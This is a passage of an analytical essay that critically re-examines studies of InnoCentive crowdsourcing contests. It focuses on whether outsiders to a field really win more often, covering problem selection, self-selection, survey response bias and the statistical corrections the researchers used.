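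Reuse may matter more in determining who enters, if people without relevant earlier work read the problem and leave. Some evidence suggests that matching affects entry. Among everyone who opened a problem statement, 37% had listed the problem's main discipline as an interest, compared with 47% of the entrants who answered the survey. This match also predicted entry when Jeppesen and Lakhani controlled for other characteristics. But they did not survey the people who opened a statement and submitted nothing, so nobody can check whether those people had less earlier work to draw on.

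Jeppesen and Lakhani's regression counts against the narrower version of the matching reading. If the winners were core experts, familiarity with similar problems and a declared interest in the discipline should have raised an entrant's chance of winning, and neither clearly did. The result is only weak evidence against the stronger version, which depends on how close an entrant is to the solution, because both variables measure how close she is to the problem. The crystallographer might have scored low on both and still known the right method.

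Entrants who ticked fewer scientific interests at registration did slightly better, which also suggests that winners were specialists. The evidence is weak, because winners and non-winners ticked about the same number on average, and the association appears only in the full regression, at the 10% significance level. In that regression, ten fewer interests have about the same effect on the chance of winning as 1.7 points on the seven-point distance scale. A short list may also mean only that someone registered in a hurry.

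Winners and other entrants differed most in the time they spent. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's data, winners reported an average of 111.75 hours and non-winners 33.49. The winners' average is very uncertain, however. The article gives a standard deviation of 42.85 hours for winners, but that number is consistent with the spread in the whole sample only if it is a standard error. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the winners' average runs from about 28 to 196 hours.

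Lakhani and colleagues had reported a smaller gap from the same survey, with winners averaging 74.1 hours and non-winners 35.7 (p = 0.009). The winners' averages in the two analyses imply totals that differ by about 1,400 hours. The longest time anyone reported was 800 hours in the earlier analysis and 1,440 in the later one, so a single winner may account for nearly the whole change. Winners probably did work longer, but about twice as long is a safer estimate than more than three times as long.

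Long hours can fit a matching story in which a specialist sees that her method suits the problem and so has good reason to spend weeks adapting it, especially if the firm wants an experimental demonstration. This is more realistic than the simplest version, in which she sends in an answer she already has, and which long hours don't fit. Persistence may also have won the prize, with the match mattering little. The survey data can't distinguish these explanations because they include no measure of how good each entrant's idea was before the work began.

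### Near enough to be relevant, far enough to be new

Jeppesen and Lakhani accept much of the case for matching. They recommend a middle position, which they call "optimal marginality". The term comes from McLaughlin's study of how Erich Fromm revised psychoanalysis, where it also implies access to the field's resources. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that broadcasting lets people in this position find problems to which they can apply "solutions they have already developed" in other settings.

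This is close to Afuah and Tucci's account of local search. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that, besides matching the problem, a winning solver must be far enough from the field's usual approach to produce something its core members would not.

It is a sensible compromise, but hard to test once the winner is known. Anyone who wins must have had relevant knowledge, and if the firm had failed to solve the problem itself, the winner's solution was probably new to it. Almost every winner therefore looks optimally marginal. Jeppesen and Lakhani measured only each entrant's distance from the field. A proper test would also have to measure the relevance of her knowledge, separately from distance and before the firm chose a winner.

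### What remains in dispute

Suppose two people enter a contest with equally relevant methods, one from inside the problem's field and one from outside it. Their chances of winning are the same on the matching reading, but on the distance reading the outsider is more likely to win because the insider's training leads her to try approaches that have already failed. The regression cannot distinguish between these readings, because the outsiders who entered may have had more relevant methods than the insiders who did.

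Both sides expect an outsider picked at random to do badly. Jeppesen and Lakhani write that any one marginal person's chance of winning is extremely low, and that most such people will gain nothing from broadcast search. The sides disagree about whether a random outsider is more likely to win than a random insider. On the distance reading, the outsider is more likely to win if the field's usual approach has already failed. On the matching reading, she is usually less likely to win, because nobody has checked that her knowledge fits the problem.

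An example shows how outsiders could win most contests even if the matching reading is right. There are 21 fields of equal size, and everyone in a field knows the same methods. For a given problem, there is a 20% chance that the methods of its own field contain the answer, and an 80% chance that the answer lies in one of the other 20 fields, each equally likely. A random insider has a 20% chance of knowing the right method, and a random outsider has a 4% chance. If someone from the right field always finds the problem and wins, outsiders still win 80% of the contests.

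But in this example, a random outsider has the better chance if the probability that the field's own methods contain the answer is below 1 in 21. On the distance reading, problems posted on InnoCentive often meet this condition. A defender of the matching reading can reply that a firm's failure shows only that its own staff and consultants lacked the answer, and that other specialists in the same field may still have it.

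## Which problems are posted and which get solved

Lakhani and colleagues report that most of the firms that used InnoCentive between 2001 and 2005 had first tried to solve their problems in their own laboratories, some for several years. Problems that a firm's chemists solved with a standard method never reached the website, so the posted problems were not a random sample of the firms' research problems.

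### What in-house failure does to the mix

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A firm has 100 research problems, of which 80 need methods from their own field and 20 need methods from outside it. Its specialists solve 75% of the 80 and 5% of the 20, and the firm posts the rest.

| Invented example | Need in-field methods | Need outside methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 80 | 20 | 100 |
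| Solved in-house | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Posted | 20 | 19 | 39 |

Problems that need outside methods make up 20% of the original set but 49% of the posted one (19 of 39). In-house specialists fail on 95% of these problems and 25% of the others, so posting only their failures multiplies the odds that a problem needs outside methods by 3.8 (95/25). The effect grows as the specialists get better at their own kind of problem. If they solved 90% of those 80 problems, eight would be posted, and 70% of the posted problems would need outside methods.

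Suppose an outsider can solve half of the problems that need outside methods and none of the others. (This is generous, since nobody knows every outside field.) She would solve 10% of the original 100 problems and 24% of the posted 39, with the same ability in both cases. A new specialist from the problem's field would solve 61% of the original 100, but his rate on the posted 39 could be lower or higher than hers, depending on why the firm failed. If the field's usual methods can't solve these problems, he solves none of them. If the firm's staff were unlucky or short of time, and he has the same 75% and 5% chances that they had, he solves 41%.

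It is hard to judge how strongly in-house failure shaped the InnoCentive problems. In the abstract of their 2006 working paper, Lakhani and colleagues describe all of them as problems the firms had been unable to solve internally, but in the body they write only that "most firms" had tried first. They do not report how many of the problems firms had tried or how many hours they had put in. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention other reasons for sending a problem outside, including a lack of spare capacity and a wish for new ideas. If a firm posts a problem because its chemists are busy, the field's standard methods may still work on it.

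### What a firm can put on a website

A firm must also be able to describe the problem to strangers. Jeppesen and Lakhani draw here on Herbert Simon's distinction between ill-structured problems and well-structured ones, which have a clear starting point and clear criteria for a solution. Most real problems begin as ill-structured, and someone has to divide them into parts before specialists can work on each one separately. These parts may still be very hard to solve.

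A contest therefore needs a problem that is easy to define and can be worked on separately, as Afuah and Tucci also held, and whose solutions the firm can check. A chemist can work on a route to one compound without knowing what the drug is for, and the firm can check the yield and purity of what she sends. The firm must also be willing to show the problem to thousands of people, some of whom may work for competitors. Lakhani and colleagues expect many organisations to hold back for fear of exposing their research programmes. Some of the firms that did post kept their descriptions vague. One title is "Challenge #2068", and another problem asks for a microbial strain that produces "an amino acid", without saying which one.

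These limits probably favour outsiders, because a newcomer can understand a problem of this kind from a two- or three-page statement. Outsiders are likely to be at a greater disadvantage when the hard part is knowing what a research programme has already tried or deciding what the question should be. A firm can't easily turn that kind of work into a contest.

Firms find this selection and drafting difficult. *Managerial challenges in open innovation*, a case study of seven chemical companies that used the same intermediary, found that all seven had difficulty getting their own scientists to take part, selecting the right problems, and formulating them so as to allow novel solutions. In the book chapter *A problem in the making*, Wallin, von Krogh and Sieg (2018) followed seven firms as they tried to turn an internal problem into one they could share, and included unsuccessful cases. They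 describe their work as a rare account of what happens inside the firm. Spradlin (2012), a former head of InnoCentive, writes from experience in *Are You Solving the Right Problem?* that most companies are not rigorous enough in defining the problems they want to solve.

An unsolved contest may therefore reflect a badly posed problem as much as a hard one. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that a firm can learn from failure that it has divided the problem wrongly or conceived it in a way that rules out a solution. Some evidence for this comes from a single company. In *Whose and which problems get solved?*, Pescher, Hutter and colleagues analysed 1,039 requests for help that employees of a multinational sent to its internal problem-solving community. Colleagues were more likely to solve a request if it was simply worded, and also if the problem was more complex. The researchers think that simple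 wording may bring in people from beyond the intended audience. These employees were answering colleagues during working hours, not competing for a prize, so the result may not hold for InnoCentive.

### What the 166 problems asked for

Lakhani and colleagues published a list of all 166 problems, with a short description and the prize for each. Most are recognisable research problems. Chemical syntheses are by far the largest group, with 71 problems, typically requests for an efficient route to a named compound. The largest prize, $105,000, was for an enzymatic route to a single form of an unnatural amino acid. Other firms offered $100,000 for ion channel inhibitors and for a stable, safe injectable placebo.

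Some entries look quite different:

- a commercial source of magnesium oxide with a high surface area ($5,000)
- five biological targets for obesity ($5,000), with similar requests for inflammation and for broad-spectrum antibiotics
- quantities of certain small molecules that the firm wanted to buy ($18,380)
- partners in China and India with experience in developing formulations ($5,000)
- new applications for a type of plastic the firm already had ($15,000)

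Someone could win the magnesium oxide contest by knowing a supplier. If that winner came from outside formulation chemistry, the discipline under which the firm had filed the problem, the win would show that useful information is widely scattered, but not that a different way of thinking had solved a problem formulation chemists could not.

The list also contains near-duplicates. One firm's request for a catalyst to link polysaccharides with polycarboxylic acids appears twice, with prizes of $50,000 and $3,000. An acrylic acid polymer appears once as a written proposal for $15,000 and once as an experimental demonstration for $60,000. The solve rate counts each entry as a separate problem, so the 166 entries amount to fewer than 166 independent tests of the method.

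Most of the posted problems appear to have been important, but they can still be an unusual selection of problems, and a long record of failed attempts makes them more unusual. Jeppesen and Lakhani anticipate the objection that the problems were unimportant, and reply that firms were paying substantial sums to settle scientific questions their own laboratories had failed to answer. This is a good reply for most of the 166 problems, since the prizes averaged $29,689, or about $4.9 million in total, and firms had no obvious reason to offer that much for puzzles. Later clients also posted long-standing problems. According to slides from InnoCentive, the drug company Roche and its partners had spent 15 years trying to find a better way to measure specimens in its automated analysers before Roche posted the problem.

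### Solve rates by discipline

Lakhani and colleagues count a problem as solved if the firm paid an award for it. By that definition, 29.5% of problems were solved overall, but the rate varied widely between disciplines.

| Discipline | Posted | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 71 | 22 | 31.0% |
| Formulation | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Analytical | 16 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Polymer | 13 | 1 | 7.7% |
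| Biochemistry | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| Biology | 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| Molecular biology | 7 | 2 | 28.6% |
| Materials science | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Toxicology | 3 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Structural diversity | 2 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Other | 5 | 4 | 80.0% |

Most of these groups are too small to estimate a solve rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96% for biology (5 of 7 solved) and from 0% to 28% for biochemistry (0 of 11). One more solved toxicology problem would have raised that discipline's rate to 100%. Only synthesis has enough problems for a usable estimate, and even its interval runs from a little over 20% to a little over 40%.

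The overall differences are probably not due to chance alone. A chi-square test on the eleven rows gives about 30 on 10 degrees of freedom, compared with about 10 expected by chance, although the test is rough with so many small groups. But the differences may reflect what firms asked for more than the disciplines themselves. Three of the seven biology problems were the requests for five biological targets, which needed only a written proposal. Since two biology problems went unsolved, at least one of these three must have earned an award. Most biochemistry problems, including the requests for an enzyme, a microbial strain and the ion channel inhibitors, required experimental proof. The discipline labels are also loose, because the 16 "analytical" problems include a request for a substance to disrupt the formation of eggs and sperm.

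These differences matter for the outsider finding because an entrant's chance of winning depends partly on which problem she picks. In another invented example, two contests have ten entrants each. The easy one attracts five outsiders and five insiders, and the firm rewards two of each. The hard one attracts one outsider and nine insiders, and nobody wins. Outsiders and insiders do equally well within each contest, but pooling the two gives outsiders a win rate of 33% (two of six) and insiders a win rate of 14% (two of 14).

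Nobody has shown that this happened at InnoCentive, but the published models do not rule it out. The part of Jeppesen and Lakhani's model that predicts winning includes no measure of the problem's discipline or difficulty. The earlier logit controlled for only one feature of the problem, whether the firm required experimental proof. Comparing outsiders and insiders within the same contest would remove differences between problems, but the 320 respondents were spread over 93 problems, only three or four per problem on average.

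### The survey covered the problems that were easier to solve

The 93 problems that the survey's respondents had worked on also differed from the other 73. Jeppesen and Lakhani compare the two groups.

| | 93 problems in the survey | 73 problems not in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 39.7% | 16.4% |
| Average prize | $24,918 | $35,767 |
| Experimental proof required | 44% | 75% |
| Average number of people who opened the problem | 307 | 157 |
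| Average number of submissions | 14.8 | 3.6 |

The percentages correspond to 37 solved problems in one group and 12 in the other. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that a large prize and a demand for experimental proof can both be signs of difficulty, and both were more common among the problems the survey missed.

Part of this gap was unavoidable, because a problem with 15 submissions has more people who might answer a questionnaire than a problem with four, and winners were more likely to respond than other entrants. The 93 problems received about 84% of all submissions, so the survey covered the contests where most entrants competed. Its coverage was much worse for contests that few people entered and that usually went unsolved. These are the problems for which a firm would most want to know whether outsiders can help, and the distance result provides little evidence about them.

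In the 2006 working paper, Lakhani and colleagues wrote that respondents and non-respondents did not differ significantly in the prizes or types of problem they had worked on. In the later article, both differences are large and highly significant. Among respondents, 30% had worked on a problem that required experimental proof, compared with 46% of non-respondents. The later comparison is the one to rely on, since it gives the figures. It means the distance result comes mainly from people who sent in written proposals.

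The 2006 analysis of which problems got solved covered 132 of the problems, more than the survey did. Firms were less likely to get a solution when they had allowed more time (p = 0.002). The researchers treat the time allowed as the firm's estimate of how complex the problem was, so firms seem to have had some idea in advance which problems would be hard. Firms that had posted more problems before were somewhat more successful, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.096). The researchers suggest that a firm's scientists may learn which problems to post and how to word them. If so, solve rates would rise over time even if solvers got no better.

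### What the firm is willing to reward

Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge two possible selection effects in their own study. They did not know how firms chose which problems to post, and they suggest that firms may have picked ones they thought strategically unimportant or solvable by outsiders. They also suggest that firms may have favoured "out-of-field" solutions, which looked different from the firms' own failed attempts.

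Anonymous judging does not prevent such a preference, because it hides an entrant's degree but not her method. After two years of trying one approach, the firm's scientists may find a variation on it unpromising and an unfamiliar approach exciting. Sometimes they will be right, because the familiar approach does not work. In other cases, they may reject a good variation that they would have accepted from someone they knew, which gives outsiders an advantage unrelated to the quality of their solutions.

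Some firms required novelty. Two of the three toxicology problems asked for "a novel mechanistic approach", and several of the synthesis problems asked for a novel route. A specialist who offered a well-known route would not have met the terms, even if the route worked.

Any bias of this kind should be strongest where the firm judges a written proposal, because nobody has yet shown whether the idea works, and weaker where it judges a tested compound. The survey's respondents had mostly submitted written proposals, so the distance result comes largely from the contests where judges' preferences could matter most. Estimating the effect of distance separately for written and experimental contests would help check this, but neither the working paper nor the article reports those estimates.

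Jeppesen and Lakhani argue in partial defence that a firm would probably not select a solution too outlandish for it to use. This limits the bias but does little to rule it out when a firm chooses between two usable solutions, one familiar and one new.

### Later solve rates

InnoCentive's later figures are much higher than 29.5%, but their definitions vary or are missing. Wazoku, which now owns InnoCentive, reported a rate of nearly 75% in an undated announcement on its blog. This is the share of public contests closing in the previous year that paid a cash award, which is close to the definition Lakhani and colleagues used.

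UKM, a Malaysian university, reproduces company figures that include an 85% success rate for "premium" challenges. The GovLab, a research centre that studies governance, repeats this rate, also for premium challenges only. Neither defines a premium challenge. UKM's page also gives totals of more than 2,000 external challenges and more than 1,500 awards. If the true totals are close to these figures, at most about 75% of all the challenges earned an award, and fewer if some had several winners. From 2001 to 2005, 49 solved problems produced 75 awards. At that ratio, 1,500 awards would mean about 980 solved problems, or 49% of 2,000 challenges.

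*Innocentive brand returns as global crowdsourcing marks 25 years* (Knowles, 2025) gives the most recent success rate, 80%, and reports that the platform has solved over 2,500 challenges. Wazoku (2025) gives the same numbers in a press release issued the same day, so the two sources amount to a single claim by the company. The numbers imply a total of about 3,100 challenges, but the company does not explain which challenges it counts or how it defines success.

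The kinds of contest have changed too. *To own or not to own?* (Mazzola, Acur and colleagues, 2018) covers contests from 2010 to 2016, in categories that include business and social innovation, whereas the 2001–2005 list is almost entirely chemistry and biology. It also distinguishes ideation contests, which collect early ideas, from theoretical and experimental ones. According to Wazoku's *Types of Challenges*, a firm has to pay for a theoretical or experimental solution only if it meets all the criteria. The same page lists requests for a partner or supplier as a separate type, while in 2001–2005 such requests were counted together with the syntheses. A change in the mix could therefore raise the overall rate even if an efficient synthesis were as hard to obtain as before.

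Results for single clients can look even better, but they cover very few contests. NASA's pilot on InnoCentive had seven challenges, one of them a 30-year-old problem in forecasting solar events. Wazoku reports that the seven challenges drew 221 submissions and that NASA made awards in all of them. An earlier announcement about three of NASA's challenges, also on the Wazoku blog, mentions both full and partial awards, so an award does not always mean that NASA got everything it asked for. NonProfit PRO's *The Rockefeller Foundation and InnoCentive Renew Partnership* gives an 80% success rate for ten challenges, which is eight successes (95% confidence interval 44% to 97%).

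Large prizes are even harder to assess. The New York Academy of Sciences' *How an Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research* cites a McKinsey estimate that prize-winning problem solvers received almost $250 million between 2000 and 2007. This total leaves out prizes that nobody won, so it cannot be used to calculate a solve rate. In Vrolijk's (2022) fieldwork on NASA's larger contests, teams that wanted to pursue opportunities in NASA's own industry were more likely to win.

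Studies of later contests can also leave out the failures. Mazzola and colleagues assembled data on 729 InnoCentive contests, all of which had ended with the firm making an award. Researchers can use these data to learn how the terms of a contest affect the number of entrants, but not how often contests succeed.

The 2001–2005 figures are better on this point because their total includes the 117 unsolved problems. Including the two cases where an employer refused to release a solution would move the solve rate only to 30.4% if they counted as solved, or 29.2% if they did not. Lakhani and colleagues do not report whether firms withdrew any problems before the deadline. They also do not count the problems that firms considered posting but held back as too secret or too hard to write down.

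## Who chooses to enter and who is surveyed

InnoCentive emails every posted problem to all its solvers, but each solver decides whether to open it and whether to submit a solution. The survey behind the outsider finding covers only people who submitted, so it can show how often outsiders won once they entered, but not how outsiders who stayed away would have done.

### How entry can reverse the comparison

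Suppose that 1,000 insiders and 10,000 outsiders hear about a set of contests, and that each person may enter one.

| Invented example | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear of the contests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Entrants | 100 (10%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Winners | 5 | 1 |
| Winners per entrant | 5% | 10% |
| Winners per head | 0.5% | 0.01% |

An outsider who enters is twice as likely to win as an insider who enters. But an outsider who hears of the contests is only a fiftieth as likely to win as an insider who hears of them. Both comparisons are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

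P(win) = P(enter) × P(win | enter),

where the last term is the chance of winning for someone who has entered. Outsiders in the example enter a hundredth as often and win twice as often once they are in, and 2 × 1/100 is 1/50.

Outsiders who enter can win more often than insiders even if outsiders are no better at the problem. People have reason to enter when the prize multiplied by their chance of winning is worth more to them than the effort. With a $25,000 prize, someone who values the effort at $500 should enter if she thinks her chance is above 2%, while someone who values it at $2,000, perhaps because he would first have to learn the field's vocabulary, should enter only if he thinks his chance is above 8%. Entrants from a group with a higher threshold will win more often, because the weaker candidates in that group stay out. In the InnoCentive survey, entrants further from the field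 reported working about the same hours as the rest, so extra work may not have kept outsiders away. But a lack of confidence, or of interest in unfamiliar problems, would raise the threshold in the same way.

The study's gender figures show the effect in real data. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that women made up 15.6% of the people who opened a problem statement, 11.4% of those who submitted a solution and 15.2% of the winners. Women who submitted were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to win as men who submitted. But women who opened a statement were no more likely to win than men who did, because a smaller share of the women went on to submit.

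The same comparison isn't possible for distance, because the researchers knew it only for people who answered the survey. It is still possible to calculate how large a difference in entry would cancel the reported advantage. If the average respondent has a 12% chance of winning, the study's distance coefficient implies a chance of about 9% for a complete insider and 21% for a complete outsider, with everything else in the model equal, a ratio of about 2.3. Among people who open a statement, complete outsiders are therefore less likely to win than complete insiders if they submit less than about 44% as often.

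We don't know whether the gap in entry was that large. As a rough guide, people who had not listed the problem's discipline among their interests submitted about three-quarters as often as those who had. That difference would not cancel a ratio of 2.3, but the comparison leaves out everyone who read only the abstract in the weekly email. It also relies on listed interests, which are a poor measure of how far someone's expertise is from the problem.

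Self-selection matters most when someone uses the figures to encourage more outsiders to enter, because the win rate of outsiders who volunteered is a poor guide to how well those who need persuading will do. In the example, ten outsiders enter and one wins. If a publicity campaign persuades another 90 to enter, they will be people who had looked at the contests and decided against entering, or who had never thought of looking. If 1% of them win, the outsiders' win rate per entrant falls from 10% to about 2%, which is below the insiders' 5%.

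### How the selection model works

Jeppesen and Lakhani correct for self-selection with a standard two-stage model. The economist James Heckman developed it in the 1970s for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, and Van de Ven and Van Praag adapted it in 1981 to yes-or-no outcomes, such as winning a prize.

The model has two equations, which the computer estimates together.

1. The entry equation gives each person who opened a problem statement a score. The score depends on features of the problem and the person, such as the prize and the number of statements the person had opened before. A random term *u* stands for everything unmeasured. If the total is above zero, the person submits.
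2. The winning equation gives each person a second score, from distance and the other characteristics of entrants, plus its own random term *v*. If this total is above zero, the person wins, but the researchers see the result only for people in their sample.
3. The two random terms may be correlated, and the model estimates the correlation, ρ. If ρ is zero, the unmeasured reasons for entering are unrelated to those for winning, and an ordinary probit on the entrants is enough. If ρ is positive, people who enter against expectations tend to be better than their recorded characteristics suggest. If it is negative, they tend to be worse.

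For someone with an entry score of *E* and a winning score of *W*, before the random terms, the chance of winning after submitting is

P(win | submit) = Φ₂(*W*, *E*; ρ) / Φ(*E*).

Φ₂ is the chance that both totals are above zero, and Φ(*E*) is the chance that the entry total is above zero. The coefficients in the winning equation instead give Φ(*W*), the chance that a person would win if everyone had to submit.

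In the preferred version, the selection term is −0.825, with a standard error of 0.156, which is strong evidence within the model of a negative correlation. Taken literally, this means that whatever unmeasured quality leads people to submit also makes them less likely to win. That is possible, since some people send in almost anything, but it conflicts with the idea that people enter when they have spotted a good answer. There are also reasons to doubt that the model measures self-selection at all.

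### Problems with the correction

The entry equation does not seem to describe who entered, because it appears to count 673 of the 993 submitters as people who never submitted. Jeppesen and Lakhani write that none of the people they dropped for having unclassifiable names had submitted anything. All 993 submitters should therefore be among the 12,786 people in the equation, and the average of the "submitted" variable should be 0.078. The published average is 0.025, or 320 people, which is exactly the number whose survey answers the researchers used. The results table also lists 12,466 people as having no observed outcome, which is 12,786 minus 320.

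If so, the equation predicts who submitted a solution and also completed the survey. The published averages show how much these two steps differ.

| | Opened a statement | Submitted | Gave usable survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 15.6% | 11.4% | 10% |
| Problem required experimental proof | 59% | 41% | 30% |
| Interests included the problem's discipline | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| Average number of problems opened before | 2.7 | 7.3 | 9.9 |

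(Except for the share of women, the middle column combines the published averages for respondents and non-respondents, weighted by their numbers.)

The values in each row move in the same direction from column to column, so the survey exaggerates the pattern of entry. The share of people whose problem required experimental proof falls by 29 percentage points from the first column to the last, and about 11 of those points come from who answered the questionnaire. The model attributes the whole fall to reluctance to enter. It is fair for the correction to cover every reason why someone's distance is missing, including not answering the survey, but one equation then has to represent two decisions made for different reasons and at different times.

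The correction also needs a variable that affects whether people enter but not whether they win once they have entered. Without one, the model can separate entry from winning only by relying on the assumed distribution of the random terms. Jeppesen and Lakhani put four variables in the entry equation alone. Two of them, the prize and the demand for experimental proof, almost certainly affect the chance of winning, because the researchers treat both as possible signs of a harder problem. The third, the number of problems opened before, may reflect experience, which could also help someone win. The fourth, an Anglo-Saxon name used as a stand-in for country of residence, is a better choice, but it had no detectable effect on entry, so it can't help the model separate entry from winning.

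The negative correlation may reflect differences in how hard the problems were. People who open a statement are more likely to submit if the prize is small and a written proposal is enough. If these problems are also easier, the people who submit to them will win more often. The winning equation includes no measure of difficulty, so the selection term may be picking it up instead. A negative ρ lowers the predicted chance of winning for people who entered when entry was unlikely, as it would be on the harder problems.

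A more basic problem is that the entry equation doesn't include distance. If outsiders need a better idea than insiders do before they submit, those who submit will have better ideas, and the coefficient on distance will include this difference. The correction can't remove it, because the model gives an insider and an outsider with the same recorded characteristics the same chance of entering. The nearest substitute in the entry equation is whether a person's interests include the problem's discipline, but its correlation with the distance rating is only −0.097. But if outsiders underestimate an unfamiliar problem and submit weak ideas, the true advantage of distance would be larger than the estimate.

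### Where the 58% comes from

The winning equation can be checked against the published averages for the 320 respondents. Multiplying each average by its coefficient and adding the constant gives

−0.376 + 0.087(2.884) + 0.671(0.1) + 0.086(4.009) − 0.033(0.466) − 0.015(10.047) + 0.002(42.789) ≈ 0.206.

The terms after the constant are distance, being female, familiarity, interest match, number of interests and hours. Φ(0.206) is 58%, the baseline at which the reported effects of distance and gender seem to be calculated. At that baseline, one more point of distance adds 3.4 percentage points, and being female rather than male adds 23.6. These match the reported 3.3% and 23.4% within the table's rounding error.

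The 58% is the chance of winning if everyone who opened a problem statement submitted an entry, but the rate could not hold in that case. An average of 240.7 people opened each statement, so a 58% chance for each of them would mean about 140 winning entries per problem, and firms never rewarded more than five. Entrants also compete for the same prize, so each person's chance would fall as others joined, which the model does not allow for.

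The formula for people who did submit gives more believable figures. Statistical software often reports the inverse hyperbolic tangent of ρ instead of ρ itself. If −0.825 is on that scale, ρ is about −0.68, and an average respondent who submits for a prize of around $15,000 has roughly an 8% chance of winning. Each extra point of distance then adds a little under 2 percentage points to that chance, close to the 1.7 that an ordinary probit gives. If ρ itself were −0.825, the chance of winning would be less than 2%, much too far below the observed 12%.

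The direction of the result does not depend on correcting for self-selection, since Lakhani and colleagues found the same direction without a correction. In the later sample of 320, the simple correlation between distance and winning is 0.088, with winners rating their problems about half a point further away than other entrants did. That difference is not statistically significant on its own (p is about 0.12). The uncorrected analysis also compares only people who chose to enter, so self-selection remains a problem.

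### Who answered the survey

Jeppesen and Lakhani report that 64.4% of winners answered the survey, compared with 30.1% of other submitters. (They count 39 winners among the respondents, but the 64.4% fits 38.) The 12% win rate in the sample is therefore about twice the rate among all submitters. At the lower rate, one more point of distance would add only about one percentage point to an entrant's chance of winning.

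Having too many winners in a sample does not by itself create a link between distance and winning. Medical researchers deliberately include a disproportionate number of patients with a rare disease when they compare them with people who don't have it. If outsiders make up the same share of the winners who answered as of all winners, and the same holds for the losers, the relative odds of winning are still correct. They can be wrong if winning affects the response rate differently for outsiders and insiders. A chemist who wins a physics contest may enjoy describing it more than a physicist does, while an outsider who lost may have forgotten the site.

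Since the researchers knew the gender of every submitter, gender shows how much damage uneven response can do.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Winners who answered | 7 of 9 (78%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Other submitters who answered | 25 of 104 (24%) | 256 of 830 (31%) |
| Win rate among all submitters | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Win rate among those who answered | 21.9% | 11.1% |

Women won 1.4 times as often as men among all submitters, but almost twice as often among survey respondents. Winning women were slightly more likely than winning men to respond to the survey, and losing women were slightly less likely than losing men to do so. These two differences accounted for the higher ratio among respondents.

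Jeppesen and Lakhani tested for this with a model predicting who answered the survey from gender, winning and the interaction between the two. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.329), even though the gap between women and men more than doubled in relative terms, and they concluded that there was less reason for concern. But there were only nine winning women, too few for the test to detect anything except an enormous effect.

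The researchers could not run the test for distance because they did not know the distance of anyone who hadn't answered the survey. They instead tested the match between a person's interests and the problem's discipline, and again found no significant effect (p = 0.386). This test is even less informative than the gender test, since the match accounts for only about 1% of the variation in distance ratings. Uneven response could have raised the distance result as much as it raised the gender result, or lowered it, and neither test would have detected it.

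The questionnaire could also favour outsiders because it covered a winning entry from each winner, even if that person had lost other contests since. If specialists each enter one contest, in their own field, while more adventurous people enter five, mostly outside theirs, and every entry has a 5% chance of winning, then a specialist has a 5% chance of winning at least once and an adventurous person has a 23% chance. The survey would record one winning entry per winner and none of their losses, so the adventurous people would appear more than four times as likely to win on distant problems, although distance had no effect on any single entry's chance of winning.

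Nobody has shown that InnoCentive's solvers behaved like this. The 993 submitters sent in about 1,640 solutions, so some must have entered several contests. People who listed more interests tended to rate their problem as further from their field (correlation 0.156). InnoCentive gave the researchers each person's number of submissions, but the equation that predicts winning does not include it. Adding it would be a simple check, and comparing individual submissions rather than people would be a better one.

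### The missing half of the curve

Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that self-selection may also hide the falling half of the inverted U that they expect. An example with three groups of 1,000 people each shows how this could happen.

| Invented example | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to solve the problem | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| People who enter, including all who are able | 400 | 400 | 8 |
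| Success rate among entrants | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |

Ability doubles from the near group to the middle group, then falls almost to zero in the far group. The success rate among entrants keeps rising across all three groups, because nearly everyone in the far group correctly judges that the problem doesn't suit them and stays out.

The study found no significant bend in the relationship, but this does not show that greater distance keeps helping, because few respondents were far enough away to reveal a decline. The average distance rating was 2.9 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If only confident people enter from a distance, more respondents at 6 or 7 would not settle the question either. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity*, which covers 230 contest solutions, has the same limitation, because every solution came from someone who had decided to submit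 one.

### Studies in which researchers chose the problem

Researchers can partly avoid this by deciding which problem a person sees. In *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, Ihl, Kleer and Reerink did this to study entry. They compared the topics of real requests for proposals in nanoscience and nanotechnology with those of more than 900,000 scientific papers to measure how far each problem was from a scientist's field. They then invited scientists to inspect randomly assigned requests, some near their field and some distant. In a follow-up experiment, the scientists chose between contract terms, which showed what it would take for them to submit a solution.

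The scientists paid less attention to problems far from their own field. For those problems, they wanted more prize money and the right to license their invention to others. For problems closer to their field, they cared more about terms that protected their existing knowledge. The researchers assigned the problems at random, so they could separate the effect of distance from differences between the people who normally read each kind of problem.

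This is direct evidence about P(enter), the first factor in the identity, and it suggests that outsiders face a higher bar for entering, as the cost example assumed. If so, outsiders could win more often per entrant without any advantage in ability, and a firm that offered enough money to attract more of them would also attract people with weaker ideas. But Ihl and colleagues measured attention and willingness to submit, so we can't tell from their experiment whether those willing to submit would have won. Scientists may also be more willing to enter in an experiment than when a real solution would take weeks of work.

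The second factor is harder to study because people have to work on problems they might never have picked. For *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014) recruited 71 roofers, 71 carpenters and 71 inline skaters, three groups in which people often avoid wearing their safety equipment because it is uncomfortable. Roofers' belts dig into the skin, carpenters' breathing masks make them sweat, and skaters' kneepads restrict movement. In a telephone interview, each participant suggested improvements for all three products in random order, spending five minutes on each.

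This produced 639 ideas, 213 from insiders and 426 from outsiders. Eight experts each scored only the ideas for their own market, rating novelty and usefulness without knowing who had proposed them. The design has two advantages over the InnoCentive survey. Everyone attempted every problem, so P(enter) was 1 for insiders and outsiders alike. Each person was also an insider once and an outsider twice, so a difference between the two roles can't come from one group being more creative. The researchers removed people who belonged to two of the groups, such as 14 roofers who skated.

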